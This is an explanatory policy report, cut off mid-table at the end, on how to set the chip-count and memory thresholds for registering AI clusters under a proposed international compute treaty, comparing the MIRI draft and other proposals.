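# Choosing the chip-count threshold for registering AI clusters under a compute treaty

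## What is a registration threshold, and why does its level matter?

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits AI development by controlling the chips used for it and how much computation is done on them. Its registration threshold is the cluster size above which the owner must declare the cluster to the treaty authorities. A cluster is a set of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs) that share a site or work together over a network. Its size is usually given in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre accelerator.

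No compute treaty is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither step comes close to an inventory of each other's chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have written a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI holds that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft would ban large training runs worldwide, under a coalition led by the United States and China, and require registration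 of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

### Why a treaty would control chips

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone with a copy of the data and algorithms can copy them again almost for free, but a chip is a physical object that does one job at a time, and its holder can refuse to let others use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) bases its case for controlling computing power on this difference. It argues that authorities can detect large clusters, exclude people from using them, measure what they can do, and watch a supply chain that runs through very few firms.

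A few companies dominate the production of advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC then packages the memory and logic together, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but they still judge that inspectors could monitor production.

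Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies of that size would have to register under any threshold anyone is likely to propose, so the choice of threshold determines which other owners must register.

Detectability supports a low threshold less than it first appears to, because small clusters need little power and space. When Sastry and colleagues discuss detectability, they have in mind machines like a 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon announced, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. By their figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, a 16-chip cluster is two servers drawing about 20 kilowatts.

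### FLOP and FLOP/s

Discussions of registration thresholds use two similar-looking units. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total arithmetic a training run uses, while FLOP/s measures how fast chips do that arithmetic. They differ as distance differs from speed. Everyday usage blurs the two. A commenter on the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs* recalls that computer engineers write "FLOPs" for the quantity and "FLOPS" for the speed, so the terms differ only in whether the last letter is capitalized.

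An H100 runs at about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The total for a training run follows from a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves, which in practice is well below 100%. If we assume 100% for simplicity, 1,000 H100s running for one day perform about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same as ten H100s running for 100 days. To turn a FLOP limit into a chip threshold, somebody therefore has to decide how long a violator might be willing to wait.

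Treaty drafters need both units because they want to limit the FLOP used to train a model but can most easily inspect chips. The prohibition is in FLOP because the amount used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. But a run that has not started has used no FLOP, and developers do not report the FLOP used in a secret run. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and work out the cluster's speed from the chips' specifications. Sastry and colleagues describe the two measures as complementary, since a regulator can use a cluster's speed to judge whether it could train a model of a given size. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both measures, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and owners to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second.

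### Cap, threshold and floor

People debating compute treaties often confuse three numbers. The levels given below for the first two come from the MIRI draft. The third is an estimate from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements.

| Number | Meaning | Unit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | The total computation above which the treaty prohibits a training run | FLOP | 10²⁴ |
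| Registration threshold | The cluster size above which an owner must declare it | H100-equivalents or FLOP/s | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Detection floor | The smallest hidden facility that verifiers can expect to find by physical signs, such as cooling equipment and power use | H100-equivalents or megawatts | roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents |

Negotiators choose the cap and the threshold, but the floor depends on what a data centre looks like from outside and how good the verifiers' instruments are.

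The threshold exists to help enforce the cap. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes on definitions that if nobody may keep more than a small amount of FLOP/s unmonitored, an illegally large run on that hardware becomes too slow to be worth attempting. Raising the cap would therefore weaken the case for a low threshold.

Lowering the threshold gives verifiers more to find even if no new chips appear, because Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden capacity successful when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. Under the MIRI draft treaty, owners must declare even clusters of between 16 and 10,000 chips, a very wide range in which cooling equipment and power bills would probably not expose an owner who failed to do so. The drafters recognize this and rely in that range on sales records, compulsory reporting under national law, interviews with technicians, and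 whistleblowers.

The draft also has a confusingly named "Monitored Threshold" of 10²² FLOP, which applies to training runs. Anyone planning a run above it must report the run in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The 16-chip threshold determines which clusters inspectors monitor. The owner of exactly 16 H100s does not have to register them but could exceed the Monitored Threshold in about a week of training, and would have to report such a run.

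### What registration involves

Article V of the MIRI draft is titled "Chip Consolidation", and registration is only part of it. The article calls a cluster above the threshold a "covered chip cluster". The duties formally fall on states, which would have to pass them on to the companies, universities and agencies that own the chips. The Coalition Technical Body, an agency that the treaty would create, would receive the registrations.

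Each state has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. For each cluster, the register must give the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects, which are the links between chips. Interconnects are included because fast links let many chips train one model together, so a list of chips alone would not fully show what the cluster can do. The state must then supply an updated register at least every 90 days.

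The Technical Body must receive at least 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer, domestic or international, and approve it before it goes ahead. Inspectors may observe the transfer. In an emergency, the owner can move the chips first but must give notice as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips count as working until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, because owners could otherwise move chips elsewhere and report them as scrapped. Salvaging parts from these chips also requires the Technical Body's express permission.

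The transfer rule covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no exemption for chips outside a covered cluster. Yet the drafters say in their notes that they decided against registering and tracking every loose chip and every sale, and they ask states only for reasonable efforts to watch the market. Read literally, the rule would make a workshop buying one accelerator wait two weeks for an international agency. Negotiators would need to clarify whether they intend the rule to cover such purchases.

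Owners of clusters below the threshold may keep their chips where they are, as long as they do not gather or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. A state also may not break up an existing cluster so that the pieces fall under the threshold.

### Declaring, monitoring and moving

A treaty could require owners only to report their clusters. The US executive order did roughly that for large clusters, asking owners to report their existence, location and total computing power. The MIRI draft attaches two further and much more significant consequences to the same threshold.

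One is monitoring. A declaration shows where chips are but not what they compute, so Article VII of the draft subjects declared clusters to continuous on-site verification. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running a sample of the operator's claimed work. If the Technical Body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The draft allows lighter or more automated arrangements for sensitive sites such as military data centres, though Scher and colleagues worry that unequal treatment might look unfair.

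The other is consolidation, which means moving chips into fewer, declared facilities where monitoring is practical. A large data centre would stay in place and in private hands, but the chips in a small cluster may have to move to someone else's data centre. Their owner would then use them remotely, which the drafters do not consider overly onerous because cloud customers already work this way. That is fair for a firm that rents most of its computing anyway, but less convincing for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises or a laboratory whose chips sit beside the instrument whose data they process. The drafters suggest that consolidation in the United States might rely on eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation, which would not be needed just to make owners register their chips.

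Many objections to a low registration threshold are objections to monitoring or relocation. A university might accept having to list its 24 accelerators every quarter but strongly oppose having inspectors in its machine room or its machines taken away. A treaty could apply registration, monitoring and relocation at different chip counts, although the MIRI draft applies all three at the same one.

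### The same 1,000 chips under two thresholds

Suppose a state keeps 1,000 H100s in one building and has told no one about them.

Under a threshold of 16, the state breaches the treaty if it has not declared the building by the deadline. An inspector who gets inside can establish the violation by counting the chips, whatever they have been used for. To hold the same 1,000 chips in groups small enough to escape registration, the state would need 63 separate sites with no shared network or joint workload, and splitting an existing cluster for that purpose itself breaches Article V. Each extra site also requires more staff and paperwork, which makes it more likely that somebody will reveal the chips.

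Under a threshold of 1,000, the same building is lawful, because the duty to declare starts above that number. To prove a violation, an inspector would have to show that a prohibited training run had taken place there, on chips outside the monitoring system meant to detect such runs. There might be little time to do this. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, on optimistic assumptions, would need two years to reach the draft's training cap. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 would need less than twelve days.

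For a verifier, then, the low threshold looks better, but it burdens owners who have no intention of cheating. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and 1,000 cost about $31 million at the same unit price. Anyone whose cluster falls between those sizes has to register only under the low threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts 16 H100s at about the size of the cluster in a well-funded university laboratory, so the low threshold would affect academic research. It also gives the inspectors many more places to visit. Article V lets the Technical Body order further consolidation when chips sit at too many locations to monitor, but this puts another burden on the owners of small clusters.

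A state that is prepared to lie can keep its 1,000 chips in one building under either rule. The low threshold makes those chips illegal to hold, which gives other states grounds to act on a purchase record or a defector's account without first learning what the chips were used for. The value of those grounds depends on how likely such evidence is to turn up, since a site this size is well below what verifiers can expect to find from its cooling and power use alone. The low threshold burdens honest laboratories whether or not anyone finds the building.

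## What thresholds have been proposed, and what do they count?

Published proposals for a cluster threshold range from 8 H100-equivalents to about 100,000. The lowest comes from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which gives 8 as a clearly safe limit. An early version of MIRI's treaty text, published on the book's companion website, sets the threshold at 16, and a footnote in *Article II* explains that this is twice the book's figure. The highest, about 100,000, is the reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110.

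Two plans by opponents of superintelligence fall in between. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), proposes policies to stop anyone from building superintelligence for the next 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibit those above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute uses figures of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

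| Proposal | Date and status | Level as written | H100-equivalents | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025, suggestion in a book | 8 chips | 8 | International monitoring |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | November 2025, amended April 2026, unofficial draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | Registration, monitoring and consolidation |
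| *A Narrow Path*, lower limit | 2025, policy plan | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 100 | Licence |
| *Keep the Future Human*, lower limit | 2025, policy essay | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | about 1,000 | Chips need regular remote permission to run |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper limit | 2025, policy plan | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | about 10,000 | Prohibition |
| *Keep the Future Human*, upper limit | 2025, policy essay | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 100,000 | Prohibition on running an AI any faster |
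| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10²⁰ operations per second | about 100,000 | Report to the US government |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | Proposed September 2024, never finalised | 10²⁰ operations per second | about 100,000 | Regular reports to the department |

The conversions divide each speed by 990 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes to 101 chips. Using 16-bit is an assumption, because Aguirre does not specify a precision, and neither do Koopmanschap and Barten when they list the figures from *A Narrow Path*. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so assuming 8-bit instead would halve every H100 count derived from a FLOP/s figure with no stated precision.

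Only the executive order ever had legal force, and it lasted about 15 months. California legislators copied the order's cluster test into a state bill, SB 1047, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Governments therefore have some experience with a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents but none with a threshold of 16.

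Aguirre's two figures are hard to compare with MIRI's 16 because neither is a threshold at which owners must register a cluster. The lower one is first a requirement on manufacturers, who would have to build or update AI hardware so that, in a fast-linked cluster of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more, the chips need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running and send it data about what they are doing. Separately, his plan would require whoever holds the hardware to report to a national agency how much computation it has performed.

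Aguirre's upper figure limits how fast an AI may run, measured by the computation that goes into a model's successive outputs. A data centre with 200,000 H100s could therefore stay within the limit by dividing the chips among several unconnected models. Koopmanschap and Barten list the figure as a strict FLOP/s threshold alongside the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, which makes it look like a maximum size for a data centre.

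Much of the remaining difference between the proposed thresholds reflects disagreement over how much training to allow. MIRI's training cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set theirs at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Someone who accepts the higher cap has little reason to worry about a cluster of 17 chips.

### Proposals with no cluster size

Of the eight plans for international control of AI that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only three set a limit in FLOP/s or chips: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Four others are mainly studies of how to verify an agreement, and leave its thresholds to the negotiators. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), mentions 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a figure that regulatory proposals often use for clusters, but the only threshold that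 Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to it is a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Other treaty proposals also regulate the training run. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* proposes a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers must follow safety rules, and a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same level as MIRI's cap. The treaty outlined in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would also use a compute threshold for AI development. A treaty of this kind restricts developers but doesn't specify which buildings inspectors may enter, so someone would still have to choose a cluster size before verification could begin.

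Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would begin by giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and an entry in a registry. Registering chips individually would make the number in any one cluster matter less, but the agreement would then have to define which chips are state of the art.

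The detailed new proposals and rules of 2026 mostly dealt with sites and purchases. In July, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposed US–China deal. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) describes registration and inspection for chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips, with no minimum number of chips for any of them. The two governments would move the chips to licensed data centres, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each side would aim to account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan assumes that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is already in large data centres that owners could declare.

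A percentage is a sensible target for a verifier, but an owner cannot tell from it whether to register. A remainder of 1.5% would still be about 17,000 chips in China, which has 1.12 million frontier AI chips according to Epoch AI data reported by Koopmanschap and Barten.

A US export rule analyzed by Fudan University requires prior approval once a project's chip purchases exceed 1,000 units and it starts to build a medium-sized cluster. The rule doesn't cover chips that a country already holds, and it counts chips regardless of their speed. Astral Codex Ten lists further US chip rules from January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, certificates of physical security and laboratory tests of chip performance, but none of the listed rules depends on cluster size. The MIRI draft's amended definition is therefore the clearest example of a 2026 treaty text that sets a cluster-size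 threshold.

### How the MIRI draft measures speed

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed counting rules. They define a "covered chip cluster" as a group of chips whose combined speed or combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s.

To find the speed, an owner or inspector adds up the ratings of the individual chips. The rating is Total Processing Performance, or TPP, a measure that the US government uses in its controls on chip exports:

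TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers multiplied

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two arithmetic operations. An H100 does about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold is 253,184, the combined TPP of sixteen H100s.

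The number 15,824 appears twice in the definition with different meanings. It is the TPP of one H100, and it is also the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of FLOP/s. Both figures are 989 × 16, by coincidence, because the threshold is 16 chips and the arithmetic is 16-bit. The earlier text on the If Anyone Builds It website has 15,840 in both places because it rounds the H100's speed up to 990 trillion FLOP/s.

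Scher and colleagues call the total "aggregate effective computing capacity". The formula makes no allowance for how well the chips work in practice, although the word "effective" suggests one. An idle chip counts as much as one that trains models all day. This makes verification easier because an inspector needs only a count of the chips and their model numbers, and the owner cannot argue that poor software keeps the cluster below the threshold.

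The formula also uses "non-sparse" speeds. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the speed a chip would reach if half the numbers were zeros, which is double the ordinary figure. An owner who used that figure by mistake would declare twice the real capacity. The draft's unit is the SXM version of the H100, which plugs into a special server board. The version sold as an ordinary PCIe expansion card is only about three-quarters as fast.

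Which chips count toward the threshold is less settled. The definition of AI chips covers GPUs, TPUs and similar accelerators, and possibly other hardware that could be repurposed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they rely on combined capacity. Chips need monitoring if they could train or run an AI and together exceed the threshold. The examples of covered clusters therefore include "every supercomputer", which would mean registering even those bought for weather forecasting.

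### Which chips belong to the same cluster

A threshold of 16 means little until someone says which chips to add together. The MIRI draft treats chips as one networked cluster if any of these is true:

- they are physically in the same place
- the combined bandwidth between their separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s
- they are networked to perform workloads together

By contrast, the executive order covered a cluster only if it met every condition at once. Fenwick summarises the conditions as a single data centre, networking of 100 Gbit/s and a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The Commerce Department's proposed rule raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s, a figure that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives for the order itself. Under either figure, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities would have had nothing to report, even if it trained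 one model across both. Fenwick's lawyers noted this weakness and cited research on training over slower links, such as Google's DiPaCo. Under MIRI's definition, the joint workload alone would make the two sites one cluster.

Location is the simplest of the three tests to apply and the most likely to cover owners who don't expect it. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers "residing in the same building", with no mention of a cable between them or a common owner. Three university departments that each keep one such server in the same basement would therefore have a covered cluster of 24 chips, although none owns more than eight. The state would have to decide who registers the cluster. The draft also doesn't specify whether two buildings on one campus count as the same location.

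The location test produces odder results with consumer hardware. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and intends the threshold to exclude most household and personal use. By that estimate, sixteen H100s have the capacity of roughly 48 to 160 ordinary computers. A hall of residence full of gaming PCs could reach the threshold, since graphics cards are GPUs. The drafters plainly don't mean to include it, but a definition that adds up every capable chip in a building needs an explicit exemption for such cases.

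MIRI chose the 25 Gbit/s figure to separate data centres from other sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes it as slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or to a business outside a data centre. Training moves a lot of data between chips, and developers have generally considered consumer connections too slow for it. A lower figure is stricter because it makes more groups of chips count as connected.

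That reasoning compares 25 Gbit/s with a single connection, but the definition sets the limit on the "sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis" (a chassis is the box that holds a server). Suppose a firm has 30 branch offices, each with one AI workstation on an ordinary 1 Gbit/s line. Each line is far below the limit, but the total may be 30 Gbit/s, depending on how one adds them up. Negotiators could fix this by stating whether the limit applies to each link, each site or the whole network.

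The opening words, which cover "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, leave a bigger gap. Seventeen chips in 17 countries are also a set, so if any set counts, the three tests for a networked cluster are superfluous. The drafters clearly do not intend this, because Article V exempts small, separate groups of chips. A treaty in force would need tighter wording, because a government in a dispute will choose whichever reading suits it.

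### The memory limit

Until April 2026, the MIRI draft defined cluster size by computing speed alone. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that the same is true of every cluster-reporting threshold proposed or enacted before its own revision.

An accelerator needs its own fast memory as well as fast arithmetic, because during training it has to store the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate results. In a large data centre, developers spread a model over hundreds of chips, and fast links let the chips behave almost like one machine, so each chip's memory matters less. Memory matters much more when small, distant sites work together over slow connections, because each site may have to hold a whole model, or a large piece of one, and the site's memory then limits how large the model can be.

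Two groups of chips can therefore have the same speed and very different uses. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the example of NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB of memory, the same as an H100, but about a third of the speed. A speed-only test counts three A100s as roughly one H100, although together they have three times the memory. Under that test, the owner of older chips could lawfully keep unregistered sites that hold much larger models than 16 H100s could.

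Training across several small sites was already a violation, but it was hard to prove. MIRI explains that each small site was legal to own, so if inspectors found one, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The amendment adds a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, equal to 16 H100s at 80 GB each, and makes any undeclared site above that limit a violation in itself.

MIRI estimates that the change forces a violator to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the same factor of five but puts the extra cost at roughly 50%, for a 10²⁵ FLOP model of equal quality. Both estimates come from models of training networks that nobody has built at this scale, and MIRI's simulator extrapolates from smaller published experiments. The increase in sites seems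 more important than the increase in cost. A government that has decided to break such a treaty can probably pay 50% more, or even double, but it would find it harder to staff five times as many secret sites without a leak.

Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that a threshold should count only speed, because measures of memory and of links between chips are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. They would keep those measures for secondary checks. However, the memory measure they discuss is how fast a chip moves data in and out, which depends partly on the software. MIRI's limit is based on how many gigabytes of memory the chip has, which is printed next to the speed on the specification sheet. Adding up gigabytes takes an inspector no longer than adding up speed.

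The amended wording is less precise than the idea behind it. The draft now refers to memory "greater than 16 H100-equivalents", but it defines an H100-equivalent only by speed, and the figure of 1,280 GB appears only in a later sentence. The treaty text also limits "accelerator memory", while MIRI's explanation of it refers to high-bandwidth memory, the expensive stacked kind in data-centre chips. Graphics cards use a cheaper type called GDDR. An animation studio with 60 cards of 24 GB each therefore has 1,440 GB of accelerator memory but no high-bandwidth memory. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats rendering farms like this as outside the limit because their memory is GDDR, which is true only if the limit applies to high-bandwidth memory alone.

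### What counts as 16 on other chips

Besides the three H100 servers, Scher and colleagues give three examples of covered clusters in the draft: a pod of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 (a single rack with 72 chips) and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. They do not calculate how many of each chip would reach the threshold, so the table below does, using the manufacturers' approximate rated speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, without sparsity.

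| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Memory each | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 80 GB | 51 | 17 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 32 GB | 18 | 41 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 17 | 10 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 | 192 GB | 13 | 7 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2.3 | 180 GB | 8 | 8 |

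A cluster must register once it reaches either limit. The two limits coincide for the B200 because NVIDIA raised speed and memory in about the same proportion, so the amendment changes nothing for B200 owners. It changes a lot for owners of older chips. A university with four eight-chip A100 servers has the speed of about ten H100s, well below the original threshold, but 2,560 GB of memory, twice the new limit. A laboratory with two H200 servers is exactly at the original threshold and well over the new limit. A single eight-chip MI300X server was below the original threshold but exceeds the new limit.

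Data-centre accelerators commonly come in servers of eight. Two H100 servers have exactly 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB of memory. The definition requires *more* than 16, so the two servers are exempt, although Article V makes this less clear by describing unmonitored chips as having capacity of *less* than 16. A single B200 server is over the threshold, with about 18 H100-equivalents and 1,440 GB. Replacing one H100 server with its direct successor therefore takes an owner from half the threshold to above it, even though the number of chips stays the same.

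A small difference in a chip's rating can also decide whether a cluster exceeds a limit. Seven B200s with 180 GB of memory each come to 15.9 H100-equivalents and 1,260 GB, just under both limits. With 192 GB each, they would exceed the memory limit. NVIDIA sells the B200's generation, Blackwell, in several versions with slightly different speeds and memory, so a treaty would need an official list that gives one rating for each product.

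A GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 chips, which run a little faster than those in a standalone B200 server. The rack comes to about 180 H100-equivalents, more than 11 times MIRI's threshold. At roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would also need a licence under *A Narrow Path*. Six racks would pass Aguirre's threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it would take more than 550 to reach the level in the executive order.

### Counting in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic

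All these conversions assume 16-bit numbers. Developers increasingly train models with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let a chip calculate faster. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a B200 about 4,500 trillion.

The number of chips allowed by a limit in operations per second depends on the precision of the arithmetic. If a treaty set MIRI's limit at 15,824 trillion operations per second without naming the precision, it would take 17 H100s or eight B200s to exceed it in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, eight H100s would reach it and four B200s would exceed it. The plans that state their limits as powers of ten have the same problem on a larger scale. A limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 101 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and 51 in 8-bit, and at 10²⁰ FLOP/s the difference is some 50,000 chips.

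TPP removes most of this ambiguity because it multiplies speed by bit length. When an H100 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, its speed doubles and the bit length halves, so its TPP stays at about 15,800. The B200's TPP stays at 36,000. A B200 server therefore counts as the same number of H100-equivalents in either format.

The same draft uses a different rule for training runs. It defines FLOP as the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so every 8-bit operation counts in full. Sixteen H100s therefore use up a training allowance twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, although their size for registration is the same in both.

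A chip's TPP is the same for every number format only if halving the bit length doubles the speed, and not all chips follow that pattern. NVIDIA's B300 performs 4-bit operations about six times as fast as 16-bit ones, not the four times that pattern implies, so its TPP is about 50% higher when calculated from the 4-bit speed. An eight-chip B300 server therefore counts as roughly 18 H100-equivalents at 16-bit and 27 at 4-bit. It would have to register either way, but if there were two limits, at 16 and 25 for example, its owner would not know which applied. The formula in the MIRI draft does not specify which format to use when a chip supports several.

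## How is a chip count derived from a limit on training?

Total FLOP is the product of chip count, peak speed, utilisation and running time, so drafters who have settled on a training cap can work backwards to the largest cluster that owners may keep without registering it:

registration threshold = training cap ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time a breach should take)

Speed and utilisation depend on the hardware and on the skill of the people using it. The drafters choose the cap and the time, which is how long a violator would have to run a cluster exactly at the threshold before passing the cap. They have to choose a time because even a small cluster can eventually do any amount of computation.

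### The calculation behind 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues do the calculation in reverse. They start with 16 H100s and work out how long those chips would take to reach each of the draft's limits, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. An H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them running at half that rate perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second. The chips would reach 10²² FLOP, the level above which a run needs approval, in 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. They would take two years to reach the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundred times higher.

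The threshold depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the prohibited run would take four years, and a threshold of 32 chips would still make it take two. Drafters should probably assume 8-bit, because the violator chooses the format.

Utilisation matters less than the choice of training cap. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) used the same kind of arithmetic to estimate the cost of large training runs. He assumed 60% utilisation, based on anecdotal evidence, and then added 50% to the cost for bugs and cluster problems. With both adjustments, the run in MIRI's case takes two and a half years. That change is small compared with the factor of 1,000 between published caps.

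The formula does not account for memory, so it may count a small cluster as capable of a run that would not fit on its chips. It also treats each cluster as working alone, although a violator who combined several sites would finish sooner.

### How long should a breach take?

A longer prohibited run gives verifiers more time to discover it. A 730-day run would be longer than any previous run and might lead to detection, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

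How much a longer training run helps verifiers depends on their chance of discovering the cluster. If, for illustration, informants, purchase records and inspections together gave them a one-in-five chance each year of finding a secret cluster, they would find 36% of violators before the end of a two-year run, but only 11% before the end of a six-month run. For clusters of 16 H100s the real chance may be much lower, since MIRI concedes that verifiers probably cannot monitor clusters of that size reliably. If the chance is close to zero, a two-year run only delays a government that is willing to wait.

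Under MIRI's assumptions, one H100 performs about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP in two years. Dividing a training cap by that figure gives the chip count in the two-year column below. The other columns show the same calculation for a shorter and a longer period.

| Training cap | Chips if a breach should take six months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 | 16 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 640 | 160 | 32 |
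| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,400 | 1,600 | 320 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 64,000 | 16,000 | 3,200 |

A tenfold higher cap allows ten times as many unregistered chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives a threshold of 160 chips for a two-year wait. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which raises the threshold to 16,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a detection floor of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so verifiers would have a reasonable chance of spotting a 16,000-chip cluster from outside unless its owner tried to conceal it.

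The formula stops being useful for very low caps. A cap below 6.2 × 10²² FLOP gives a two-year threshold of less than one H100, which no rule about clusters can enforce. A commenter on MIRI's post suspected that 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence. The commenter argued that enforcement would then be very impractical and that governments should plan so that they don't have to attempt it.

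The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on training that starts from a model built before the treaty. It includes this cap because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it can try to stop them from making large changes to them. Sixteen H100s would pass the lower cap in 73 days, and the registration threshold would have to be 1.6 H100s for that to take two years. The two-year figure for sixteen H100s therefore applies only to training from scratch, which a violator has less reason to do when they can build on an existing model.

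### What the published pairs imply

Other plans pair a limit on training with a limit on speed, so the same division gives the time a cluster at the speed limit would need to reach the training limit. The times below assume that each cluster achieves 50% of the speed stated in the document. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Plan | Speed limit | Training limit | Time to reach it |
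|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, approval | 16 H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 15 days |
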